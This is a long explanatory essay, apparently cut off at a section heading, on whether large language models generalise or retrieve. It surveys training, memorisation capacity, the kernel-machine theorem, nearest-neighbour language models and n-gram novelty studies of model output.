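# Do large language models generalise or retrieve, and can what they have learned be extracted?

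## Two questions about what a language model has learned

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and computes what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Companies build them by adjusting a very large set of numbers to fit a very large collection of text. The resulting program can translate, answer questions and write software, although no programmer wrote rules for these tasks.

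People disagree about what the fitting produces. One view is that the numbers amount to a store of the text, and the program answers by copying or blending the nearest passages. The opposing view is that the fitting forces the numbers to encode rules and structures, which still work when no passage supplies the answer. Under either view, there is also the practical question of how people can find out what the numbers hold and get it into a form they can use. Theory offers limited help. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of the theory of language models, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) conclude that engineering is far ahead of explanation and that researchers still have to treat these systems largely as black boxes.

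### How training works and how a model writes

Training begins with a corpus of web pages, books, code and scientific articles. Engineers filter it and remove duplicates, partly because a model is more likely to memorise a passage that is repeated. Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a long chain of arithmetic operations containing adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The largest models have trillions of them.

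Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow. The training program looks up the token that actually came next and computes a loss:

loss = −log p(actual next token | preceding tokens)

The loss is small when the model gave the actual token a high probability. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over a corpus that may contain trillions of tokens. The procedure improves the predictions without specifying what the weights should hold. Pham (2026) points out in the doctoral thesis *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* that such an objective leaves open what a model should do with text that was not in its training set. A model that reproduced its training set perfectly would, in a narrow sense, have met the objective.

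Developers then adjust the weights further by fitting the model to sample dialogues that people wrote and by applying reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The score may come from human preferences or from a program that checks a sum or runs a piece of code. The weights therefore change in response to text that the model itself produced, some of which no person ever wrote. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) cites this later training to argue that next-token prediction is one stage among several, and that the sceptics' favourite label described models that had gone through little else. That history is fair, but it doesn't settle whether models generalise or retrieve, because reinforcement learning changes which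 outputs are probable, and a store of passages could also become better at returning the right ones.

The program writes by drawing one token at random according to the computed probabilities, appending it to the text and running the model again. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens; at zero, the program always takes the top one. Miller (2026), in *Humanity's Best Invention*, notes that the newest models still produce text by the same loop as the first GPT. Because the program samples each token, a passage can be largely present in the weights and still rarely appear in the output. If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, the whole passage comes out about once in 200 attempts; at 0.99 per token, it does so about 60 per cent of the time.

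### The retrieval hypothesis

Nearest-neighbour retrieval means finding the stored examples most similar to an input and copying or averaging their continuations. A pure nearest-neighbour text generator would keep every context in the corpus together with the token that followed it. For a new context c, it would compute the probability of a next token y as

p(y | c) = Σᵢ sᵢ(c) · [yᵢ = y]

Here yᵢ is the token that followed stored context i, and the bracket equals 1 when that token is y and 0 otherwise. The share sᵢ(c) grows with the similarity between c and stored context i, and the shares add up to 1. The generator copies when one neighbour has a share of 1 and blends when several have nonzero shares. The retrieval hypothesis is that a trained language model behaves like this generator, with the corpus compressed into its weights instead of stored in a table.

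The hypothesis cannot be tested until "similar" is defined. If the similarity measure placed "245 + 821" next to every other sum that comes to 1066, the generator would answer correctly by lookup, but only because computing the similarity already involved doing the arithmetic. Restricting similarity to wording and topic gives a version worth testing, because its predictions can turn out to be false.

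The retrieval view predicts that any long stretch of a model's output, even if it looks new, will resemble some stored passage, with most of the novelty where passages are joined. On unfamiliar tasks, accuracy should fall as the distance to the nearest stored example grows, and the mistakes should look like correct answers to similar questions. When the numbers in a familiar puzzle are changed, the model should often give the old solution. Researchers should find mechanisms inside the model that match the input to traces of particular passages, but not a procedure, such as one for carrying a digit in addition, that works for thousands of sums with no passage in common.

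Generalisation, meaning correct output on inputs that no stored example answers, predicts the reverse on each point. One model could still do both, and Pham's experiments show how that might happen. They used diffusion models, which generate by removing noise step by step, whereas standard chatbots write one token after another. With little training data, the image models could only reproduce their training examples. With more data, they began to produce blends that matched no stored image, and with still more, they produced properly new images. Pham then corrupted sentences and had text models of roughly 24 million to 384 million parameters restore them. Models with small training sets restored the training sentences perfectly and failed on unseen ones, but with the full training set the recovery rates for training and unseen sentences converged. Larger models needed more data before this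 change occurred. These models are tiny by commercial standards and differ in design from standard chatbots, so the thresholds do not carry over. The same training procedure led to memorisation or generalisation depending on how much data the model had for its size, and that pattern may carry over.

### Four grades of novelty

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "new" to mean different things. Output is least new when it repeats a training passage token for token, as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 sometimes did at length. Anyone who has the training corpus can find such copying with a text search.

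Paraphrase keeps the content of a source but changes the words, so a text search misses it, and a reader who does not know the source may take it for original thought. The line between paraphrase and copying is not sharp. Gan and colleagues describe work on "mosaic memory", in which a model assembles a memorised passage from many partly overlapping near-duplicates in the corpus. Removing exact duplicates would not remove this kind of memory.

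Recombination produces a new whole from parts that each have a source. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang gives the example of a chatbot describing the loss of a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence. Presumably nobody had written that before, although both the subject and the style are common. A nearest-neighbour generator could manage some recombination, such as splicing two passages, but keeping a style and a subject consistent over several paragraphs requires more than averaging the next token.

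Rule application is the grade of generalisation incompatible with the retrieval hypothesis. The model produces the correct output by following a procedure that works across a range of inputs. One correct answer to a sum is weak evidence of this, since the sum might be on a web page in the training corpus. The evidence has to be a pattern of success on cases that the corpus could not have covered.

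So neither copying a page nor writing a sentence nobody has written before shows whether a model has learned any rules.

### The positions

The sceptics' best-known phrase, "stochastic parrots", comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities and without reference to meaning. When people talk, each forms a picture of what the other believes and intends, and uses it to fill in what the words leave out. Training text contains the words but not the act of sharing a thought with a listener. Bender and colleagues therefore argue that a model has no communicative intent, and that readers supply the coherence they think they find in its output.

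That account contains two claims. The first, that a language model stitches text together, is about mechanism and comes close to the retrieval hypothesis. The second, that the model has no intent, is about meaning, and it would still hold if researchers found a mechanism in the weights that added numbers perfectly. A pocket calculator, for example, has no intent even though it computes sums rather than looking them up. The argument about communication supports only the second claim, which may be why the phrase "stochastic parrot" has caused so much confusion. Singal, in *Here's An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid*, reports the researcher David Manheim's complaint that people repeat the phrase without specifying any argument.

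Bender has since changed her wording more than her view. In *Stochastic Parrots*, a post from May 2026, she calls the phrase one of several attempts to make vivid what these models do, gives "synthetic text extruding machine" as another, and denies ever having said that "AI is a stochastic parrot". In a 2026 interview with El Español, *Emily Bender, experta en IA*, she maintains that readers imagine a mind behind the text where none exists.

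In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, Chiang (2023) compares a language model to a Xerox photocopier that saved space by storing one copy of similar-looking regions. The machine printed a sharp, readable floor plan on which rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres were all labelled 14.13. Chiang proposes that a language model also compresses the web lossily, at a ratio of perhaps a hundred to one, and fills the gaps by interpolation. On this view, fabricated answers are to be expected, because the model reconstructs text after discarding most of it. He also argues that people credit the model with understanding because it rephrases text, where a search engine would quote it.

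Chiang also states the best objection to his own view. The most compact way to store a million worked sums is to derive the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program, so extreme compression might require understanding. He replies with the example of GPT-3, the 2020 model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT. It almost always added two-digit numbers correctly but got only ten per cent of five-digit sums right, apparently because it did not carry the 1. Chiang grants that most of its correct answers appear nowhere on the web, so even his example suggests that GPT-3 had learned a shallow pattern, something between a stored answer and a rule, rather than just looking answers up.

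Chiang wrote in his essay that the analogy would no longer hold if models produced text good enough to train their successors. *Contra Chiang on Machine Consciousness*, a reply of June 2026, argues that this happened within a couple of years, with developers routinely training on model output and measuring improvements when they used it appropriately. It also cites gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and new mathematical proofs. Developers can check generated text and discard the bad part before training on it, so some of the improvement may come from the checking. Still, Chiang's condition looks at least partly met. His later essay in *The Atlantic*, which Toohey (2026) summarises in *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*, is about consciousness. In it he treats the chatbot as a fictional character, like a Julius Caesar in generated dialogue.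 A program could write such a character from stored passages or from learned rules, so this argument does not settle whether models generalise or retrieve.

A week after the JPEG essay, Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) offered a rival analogy. It treats everything people have written as one random sample of what they could have written. Training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from orange juice, and sampling puts randomness back. On this view, a model's failure to quote exactly is not a defect, because its output is a new sample of the same kind of text, whereas a JPEG decoder returns a damaged copy of one particular image.

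Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who studies automated planning, described what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval" in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). In his account, a language model rebuilds a plausible completion token by token, rather than returning an exact record as a database does, and people can mistake the result for reasoning. Later that year, he and his colleagues classed OpenAI's o1, a model trained to write out long intermediate steps, as a new kind of system that might overcome the limits of ordinary language models.

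François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test how well a system copes with novelty. In a 2023 essay on prompting, he described a language model as a database of programs. On this account, the prompt retrieves a small reusable procedure, such as "rewrite this in the style of", and applies it to the input. The model is still retrieving, but the procedure can run on text that nobody has seen before. Chollet thought the limit was tasks for which the model has no stored program. In December 2024, after OpenAI's o3 scored well on ARC, he wrote that it could adapt to new tasks, and suggested that it did so by searching for new programs as it ran.

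*Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, instead compares the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. In *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung*, published in Programmable Mutter, Farrell extends the comparison to folklore. He argues that a model resembles the tradition of stock characters and plots that a storyteller draws on, but lacks the storyteller who shapes a tale for an audience. This view is compatible with generalisation, because a tradition contains patterns as well as finished tales, and the patterns can generate tales that nobody has told.

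The opposing argument is that sufficiently good prediction requires structure. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the example of a detective novel in which the next word is the culprit's name, which the detective is about to reveal. He argued that predicting that word well requires having worked out the plot. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in the same year that nobody can predict the next word really accurately without understanding the sentences before it.

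The argument shows that training rewards structure, but training may still fail to find it. A rule for carrying the 1 would have lowered GPT-3's loss, and its corpus surely contained explanations of carrying, yet Chiang's evidence suggests that the model did not learn the rule. How often training finds such rules is an empirical question, and Sutskever himself said in a 2025 interview that current models generalise dramatically worse than people do.

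Hardly anyone in this dispute argues that a language model is purely a nearest-neighbour generator. Chiang allows that a model can learn regularities that go beyond stored answers, and Chollet allows that it can store procedures. The disagreement is about how general the stored items are and whether a model can build new ones.

### Getting the knowledge out

Nobody has written down what a model's weights hold in a form people can read. An engineer can print every number in the model and learn nothing from the printout about Russian grammar or supply and demand. For example, no document recorded GPT-3's faulty procedure for addition, so people had to examine its wrong answers closely to infer that it was leaving out the carry.

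"Extracting" such knowledge can mean questioning the model, or reading a property from the numbers it computes while processing a text, to get stated facts that someone can check. It can also mean getting another model. In knowledge distillation, developers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. The student acquires the teacher's ability, but its weights are just as unreadable. In the most demanding sense, extraction means that a person understands what the model had learned well enough to explain or use it without consulting the model again. Success in one sense doesn't guarantee success in the others. A student could match its teacher on every test without anyone understanding what either model had learned, and a long list of true answers may not reveal the rule behind them.

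How much can be extracted from a model depends on what its weights hold. If they hold passages of training text, extraction can at best recover documents that already exist, usually in degraded form. Chiang asks what use a blurry copy is to people who still have the original. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that even unreliable answers could help someone looking for dangerous knowledge, who could treat them as clues to the training data and refine a search accordingly. They also warn that attackers can recover personal information from a model, and more easily from a larger one.

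If the weights hold rules, extraction could yield something that no document states, such as a regularity spread so thinly over millions of pages that no reader would have pieced it together. A student model might then learn the rule from examples unlike those its teacher was trained on, and a person might learn it directly. Successful extraction would also be evidence against retrieval. Lookup no longer explains an ability once researchers can write out a procedure they found in the weights, show that the model uses it, and show that it gives right answers on inputs far from anything in the corpus.

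## Theory: nearest-neighbour prediction and the limits of storage

One mathematical result seems to settle the dispute in favour of retrieval before anyone runs an experiment. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, considered gradient descent, the technical name for the weight-adjusting procedure described earlier. He argued that it always produces something close to a kernel machine, which keeps its training examples and answers a query x by adding up a contribution from each:

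y(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

K is the kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, aᵢ is the weight given to training example i, and b is a constant. Domingos writes that a kernel machine "simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for prediction". The formula closely resembles the nearest-neighbour generator described earlier, so if he is right, deep learning might be a form of retrieval that is unusually good at finding relevant examples.

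### The derivation, and what it leaves open

Let w stand for the model's weights, y(x) for its output on input x, and L for the loss summed over the training examples. The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, the list of rates at which a quantity changes as each weight changes. If the training steps are infinitely small, the weights move continuously downhill:

dw/dt = −∇L

When the weights move, so does the output on the query:

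dy(x)/dt = ∇y(x) · dw/dt

The loss depends on the weights only through the outputs on the training examples. Its gradient is therefore Σᵢ L′ᵢ ∇y(xᵢ), where L′ᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes as the output on example i rises. Substituting this gives

dy(x)/dt = −Σᵢ L′ᵢ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ)

Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives the final output, with y₀ as the output of the untrained model:

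y(x) = y₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ L′ᵢ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ) dt

Domingos then defines the "path kernel" K(x, xᵢ) as the integral of ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ) over training. Two inputs count as similar if the changes to the network's weights that raise the output on one also raise it on the other. Multiplying and dividing each term by K(x, xᵢ) gives the kernel-machine formula. The coefficient aᵢ is minus the average of L′ᵢ, with moments when x and xᵢ were more similar counting for more, and b is y₀(x).

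The algebra is correct for the case it covers, but real training takes finite steps. Courtois, Morel and Arias showed in *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) that finite steps add an error term that grows with the sum of the squared step sizes. Developers also mostly use variants of gradient descent, such as Adam. Domingos expected a similar result to hold for these variants but did not prove it.

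A model with a single weight shows that the formula can hold even when a model has learned a general rule. Suppose the model computes y = wx, w starts at 0, and the training examples are 1 → 2, 2 → 4 and 3 → 6. Gradient descent on the squared error moves w to 2, so the model learns to double numbers. Given 100, it outputs 200, which the formula splits into contributions of about 14, 57 and 129 from the three examples. The model is therefore a kernel machine, but a nearest-neighbour generator could not produce the same output. It can only average 2, 4 and 6, because its shares are never negative and add up to 1, and neither restriction applies to the weights in a kernel machine.

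The predictions also depend heavily on how similarity is measured. Domingos points out that the peaks of a sine wave can be arbitrarily far apart as inputs and still be close together under the path kernel. As with "245 + 821" earlier, the similarity measure may already contain the computation. The path kernel uses the gradients at every point that the weights pass through during training, and the training data determine that path, so whatever the network has learned by a given moment affects what counts as similar from then on. This counts against Domingos's own view that training only selects among ready-made features. He holds that the gradients come from a function fixed in advance by the network's design, and he doubts that deep networks discover new representations at all.

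Domingos concedes a further difficulty in a remark after the proof. In an ordinary kernel machine the example weights are fixed once training ends, but his weights aᵢ depend on the query, because the average that defines them depends on similarity to the query. Courtois and colleagues find this dependence hard to interpret and prefer to leave the result as an integral. Domingos's alternative is to include L′ᵢ in the kernel. "Similarity" then includes how wrong the model was about example i during training, so A can be more similar to B than B is to A.

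Courtois and colleagues also tried the idea on small networks. On simple tasks, the networks got everything right and the kernel helped to explain how. On a harder task, recovering a shape from its boundary, the networks failed on shapes too unlike those in the training set, as one would expect from Domingos's account. But the theorem holds for the networks that succeeded as well as for those that failed. It would hold for a network that copied its training set and for one that had learned the rules of arithmetic, so it can't be used to distinguish between them.

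### A model with a real lookup table

Researchers have also built language models that undeniably retrieve. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, took a trained model with 247 million parameters and ran it once more over its own training text, 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. For every token they saved a pair: the list of numbers that the model computed from the preceding context, and the token that came next. Given a new context x, their program finds the 1,024 saved contexts whose numbers lie closest to those for x. Each neighbour votes for the token that followed it, with a vote that shrinks exponentially with distance. The program then mixes this prediction with the model's own:

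p(y | x) = λ p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y | x)

Here p_kNN is the prediction from the neighbours, p_LM is the model's, and λ sets how much weight each gets. On Wikipedia text the best λ was 0.25.

The lookup table reduced perplexity on unseen articles from 18.65 to 16.12. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a model that always split its probability equally between 16 tokens, including the correct one, would score 16. The drop means that the geometric mean of the probability given to the actual next token rose by about 16 per cent. (The paper's headline figure of 15.79 includes a separate method for reusing recent words from the same article.) In a second experiment, a model trained on 100 million tokens and given a lookup table made from about 3 billion reached a perplexity of 13.73, better than the 15.17 reached by a model trained on all 3 billion tokens without a table.

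The table improved the model's predictions even though the model had already trained on the text in it, which suggests that the model's weights did not hold that text in usable form. The gain therefore doesn't imply that language models already work mainly by retrieval and that the table just helps them do it. Khandelwal and colleagues inspected examples by hand and found that the table helped most with names, facts and sentences that nearly repeated a training sentence, which one would expect a model to lose when it cannot store everything.

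The table also relied on what the network had learned. When the researchers replaced the table with an n-gram model, which matches exact runs of words, perplexity improved by only about 0.2 points. They give the example that any English speaker knows "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" should have the same continuation, even without knowing what it is. The network provided this kind of judgement, which let the table supply the title. These results don't show how the network makes its own predictions, which still made up three-quarters of the mixture.

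Larger models gain less from a lookup table. In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023), adding one cut the perplexity of an 82-million-parameter model by 19 per cent, from 18.25 to 14.84, but that of a 774-million-parameter model by only 8 per cent, from 10.56 to 9.76. This result is consistent with both retrieval and generalisation, since a larger model might benefit less because it has stored more or because it generalises better.

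### How much the weights can hold

If a language model retrieves passages without an external table, it must store them in its weights, which have a finite capacity. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this capacity by training models on random strings. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing information about them.

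Each string had 64 tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. If a trained model gives a string probability p, someone who has the model can encode the string in −log₂ p bits. The saving, 704 minus that number, is what the model has memorised about the string. Morris and colleagues added up the savings over the whole dataset and repeated the measurement with larger and larger datasets. The total rose and then levelled off, and they took that level as the model's capacity. Capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter for models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not reach the most a model could store.

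Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that the best models stored about 2 bits of fact per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varied wording. No model stored more than 2.3. With 100 appearances per fact, the figure fell to about 1. The training data were biographies of imaginary people, with the birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer drawn at random, so that each person carried about 47.6 bits of fact beyond the name. From a trained model's accuracy on these facts, they calculated the fewest bits it could be using to store them.

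Morris and colleagues count everything the model retains about a sequence of tokens, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, although their models also used capacity to learn the sentences around them. Their models could also use the facts to answer questions, and storing a birthday in a form that can answer a question may take more capacity than storing a string to be recited. The two studies also differed in how often they repeated the training data. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on batches of 2,048 strings, so a model trained on 16,000 strings saw each one roughly 128,000 times.

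There is probably no single constant for how many bits a model can store per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a working range of 2 to 4 bits, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues, with random labels in place of random strings, and got only about 0.8. Estimates of how much knowledge a model of a given size can hold differ even more. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites work by Lu and colleagues estimating that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data to store the facts in Wikidata, a public database.

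For the question of whether a model can store its corpus, 3.6 bits is a generous figure, and it is still far too small. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens:

8 billion parameters × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits ≈ 3.6 GB

15 trillion tokens × about 4 bytes ≈ 60 TB

The text is about 17,000 times larger than the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues put the same corpus at around 7 TB, which is less than half a byte per token and so makes sense only for heavily compressed text. Even at that size, the corpus is about 1,900 times larger than the capacity, whereas Chiang imagined a compression ratio of perhaps a hundred to one. Divided evenly, the capacity is about 2 bits for each thousand-token page, enough to record which of four kinds of page it was. A model of this size therefore cannot hold even a blurred copy of every page.

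A model need not divide its capacity evenly across the corpus, however. If general knowledge of the language reduced the space needed for an unfamiliar passage to 3 bits per token, 28.8 billion bits would hold almost 10 billion tokens word for word, provided the model stored nothing else. That is less than a tenth of one per cent of the corpus, but it is about 96,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. Training would favour passages that recur. Storing a speech that appears on 10,000 web pages takes up space once but lowers the loss on every copy, which makes it less surprising that researchers have recovered whole books from some models. The calculation therefore rules out the version of the retrieval hypothesis in which the weights contain the whole corpus, but not one in which they contain its most repeated parts.

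The argument is weaker for larger models. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, could store about 240 bits per page, which might be enough for a rough gist. None of these studies measured capacity near that scale; the largest model in Allen-Zhu and Li's main experiments had half a billion parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that when useless text outnumbered useful text seven to one, the capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20, although marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two. A web corpus contains plenty of useless text, so a commercial model may well store less per parameter than these experiments suggest.

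Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real web text. The models stored datasets that were small enough to fit, and their predictions on unseen text began to improve once a dataset exceeded their capacity. Pham found much the same pattern in diffusion models. Morris and colleagues theorise that a model without room to store each example separately has to save space by sharing information between examples.

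Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, dispute the idea that memorisation comes first. They invented a grammar with 60 words in six categories. Encoding a six-word sentence takes 35.4 bits with no knowledge of the grammar and 20.9 bits with knowledge of the grammar alone. Early in training, the number of bits the models needed fell towards 20.9 for both seen and unseen sentences. Only later, and only in the larger models, did it fall below 20.9 for seen sentences and rise for unseen ones.

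The two findings may be compatible. Morris and colleagues compared models trained on datasets of different sizes, whereas Wang and colleagues tracked individual models during training. A model could learn a simple grammar quickly and then use its spare capacity to memorise the sentences. In either case, memorisation is strongest where a model has plenty of spare capacity and sees the same data repeatedly. A commercial model sees much of its corpus only a few times, but sees famous passages very often.

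### Why good prediction can require memorisation

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that dropping the rarest examples first can be a mistake when a model is short of space. He defined a learning procedure as memorising an example's label if the resulting model gives that label when the example was in the training set, but probably would not have given it otherwise.

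His argument starts from the observation that real data have a long tail, in which a few kinds of case are common and a great many are rare. If one kind makes up a millionth of all cases, a training set of a million examples will contain about one example of it, and a model that ignores that example will lose almost no accuracy. But 100,000 such kinds together make up a tenth of all cases. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, explains that a mislabelled example and the only representative of a rare group look statistically the same during training. To be accurate on the rare groups, a model therefore has to memorise both, including the errors.

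Feldman's theorem is about memorising labels in classification, not passages of text, so it doesn't imply that a language model must be able to reproduce web pages. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites supporting experiments on images and language, but says it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets. It adds that memorising can do harm when many labels are wrong. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first work to test the theory on language tasks. The need to memorise plain facts hardly depends on the theorem, because no rule will produce an obscure person's date of birth, and a model that has seen the date once must either store it or guess.

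In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), Zhou, Ma and Ge extend Feldman's argument by suggesting that a model may handle new cases better by combining rare examples it has memorised.

This still leaves the question of whether storing exceptions damages the rules. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, designed a setting simple enough to answer it with mathematics. Every input x is a list of d random numbers. A hidden list of weights, w⋆, defines the rule:

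label = +1 if w⋆ · x > 0, and −1 otherwise

Most training examples have the label that the rule gives. The remaining fraction ε, the "facts", have labels decided by a coin toss. The training data doesn't mark which examples are which. Farné and colleagues calculate two error rates for the trained model: how often it gets the facts' labels wrong when it sees those examples again, and how often it breaks the rule on new inputs.

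A linear model, with one weight for each number in the input, cannot keep both errors low. Even a model that had found w⋆ exactly would get half of the facts wrong, because the coin tosses are unrelated to the rule. A network with a fixed, random first layer becomes a kernel machine as its width grows without limit, and in this setting only two properties of the kernel matter. Its linear part, of size μ₁, learns the rule, and its nonlinear remainder, of size μ⋆, can fit arbitrary labels. If μ⋆ is above zero and training puts almost no penalty on large weights, the model recalls every fact.

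What this costs in rule learning depends on the balance between the two parts. For models trained on squared error, there is one balance at which it costs nothing compared with any other kernel of this type:

μ₁ / μ⋆ = [π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2)

When facts make up a tenth of the training set and there are two rule-following examples for every input dimension, the balanced model recalls every fact and breaks the rule on 20.8 per cent of new inputs. The lowest error rate any method could achieve on the rule, whether or not it remembered the facts, is 20.1 per cent. The relative gap widens with more data. Quadrupling a large training set halves the kernel machine's error but would cut the ideal method's to a quarter.

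The balanced model is a kernel machine in the full sense, because its example weights are the same for every query. It stores its exceptions perfectly but has also learned most of a rule that applies to inputs it has never seen. So even if Domingos's theorem showed that every network is a kernel machine, it would not follow that networks only store examples. Finding a memorised passage in a model is also not evidence against the same weights containing rules.

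The mathematics assumes a first layer that never learns, so Farné and colleagues also trained image networks that learn their own features. They used 6,144 pictures, of which 1,228 were cars with random labels and the rest were cats and dogs with correct labels. They varied the penalty on large weights in the final layer. With random features, the network failed to recall a substantial share of the car labels at the penalty that worked best for distinguishing new cats from new dogs. A four-layer network with learned features recalled every car label at its best penalty, and it was also more accurate on the cats and dogs. The researchers do not claim that the extra layers explain the difference, and a language model has to handle far more complicated rules than those for distinguishing cats from dogs.

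## Comparing generated text with the training corpus

The storage limits still allow a model to copy a great deal of text if the corpus repeats it. To measure how much a model copies in ordinary use, researchers let it write freely and then search its training corpus for what it wrote. This differs from deliberately trying to extract memorised text.

### Counting what is new

An n-gram is n consecutive words or tokens. The n-gram novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that do not occur in a given corpus. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) illustrates the measure with letters in place of words. The toy corpus is "hello$world$", where the dollar sign marks the end of a document, and the text being tested is "lloyd".

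| n | n-grams in "lloyd" | Absent from the corpus | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l, l, o, y, d | y | 1/5 |
| 2 | ll, lo, oy, yd | oy, yd | 2/4 |
| 3 | llo, loy, oyd | loy, oyd | 2/3 |
| 4 | lloy, loyd | lloy, loyd | 2/2 |

(A sentence in the paper defines novelty the other way round, as the share of n-grams that do occur, but the example and the reported figures use the sense given here.)

The paper's second measure finds, at each position, the length of the longest run ending there that occurs in the corpus, then averages these lengths. A higher average means more copying. For "lloyd" the lengths are 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1, so the average is 1.4.

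A novelty figure means little on its own because it depends on the length of the word runs being checked. Almost any text has no new single words but consists entirely of new 50-word runs. Researchers therefore need to compare the figure with one for similar human writing, measured against the same corpus, and the result depends heavily on which human writing they choose.

### RAVEN and Rusty-DAWG

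McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) ran the first broad comparison of this kind, called RAVEN, in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* A journal published the work in 2023, but the models are small by current standards. Three of the four models were trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia: an LSTM, which is an older design that reads text one word at a time; a Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots; and Transformer-XL, which combines features of both. The fourth, GPT-2, was trained on 7.7 billion words of web pages. Each model received the opening of a document outside its training set and wrote about 1,000 more words. The baseline was the human author's own continuation.

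Over short runs of words, the models' text was less novel than human text. For the models trained on Wikipedia, 2 to 3 per cent of two-word runs were absent from the training text, against 6 per cent for the human text. For three-word runs, the figures were 17 to 22 per cent against 31 per cent. Beyond about six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text.

Several times, however, GPT-2 reproduced a passage of more than 1,000 words from its training set word for word. McCoy and colleagues suspected that repetition in the corpus was responsible. For example, the Wikipedia corpus contains 159 articles about individual years of the Boat Race, a rowing competition, and all three models trained on Wikipedia reproduced a 100-word passage that appears 56 times in the corpus.

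McCoy and colleagues also found that about 74 per cent of Transformer-XL's sentences had a grammatical structure that no training sentence shared, almost the same as the 76 per cent for human text. GPT-2 assembles words from fragments, so it can coin words that its corpus does not contain, and 96 per cent of the words it coined were well formed. In one case, it wrote "Sub-epineopterygoid" after text containing "epineopterygoid", a word absent from the training set. It is hard to see what similar stored text could have supplied the new word, and the researchers take it as a sign that GPT-2 had a general way of attaching prefixes. After a prompt containing "torero", the Spanish word for a bullfighter, GPT-2 wrote "tearingros", apparently by treating "tore" as the past tense of "tear". That looks more like a crude analogy than a rule, so the same model seems to have used both.

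Merrill and colleagues repeated the n-gram comparison on a much larger scale. They studied the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a public corpus of 334 billion tokens. Their search program, Rusty-DAWG, uses a data structure from genetics, so search time does not depend on the size of the corpus. The largest model wrote 500 documents of 1,000 tokens without a prompt, and the result was the opposite of RAVEN's. Pythia's text was slightly more novel than human text for runs of up to four tokens, with 8 per cent of its two-token runs new, against 5 per cent in human text. It was less novel for longer runs, with 93 per cent of its ten-token runs new, against 98 per cent in human text.

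Larger models copied more, with the average length of the longest matching run rising from 4.2 tokens for the smallest Pythia model to 6.2 for the largest. The average for human text was 4.7, and by this measure the three smallest models copied less than people did. Merrill and colleagues suggest that larger models have more room to memorise, which fits the capacity measurements described earlier.

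The sampling settings mattered more than model size. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cut the share of new ten-token runs from 93 to 71 per cent. The weights were the same in both cases, so a novelty score describes a model together with its settings. Part of the reason for the drop is that Pythia gives extra probability to continuations that appeared in its training data, and sampling at a low temperature picks those continuations more often. When a run of more than ten tokens occurred in the training data, the model's loss on the run's final token was roughly half what it was otherwise.

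### Why the two studies disagree

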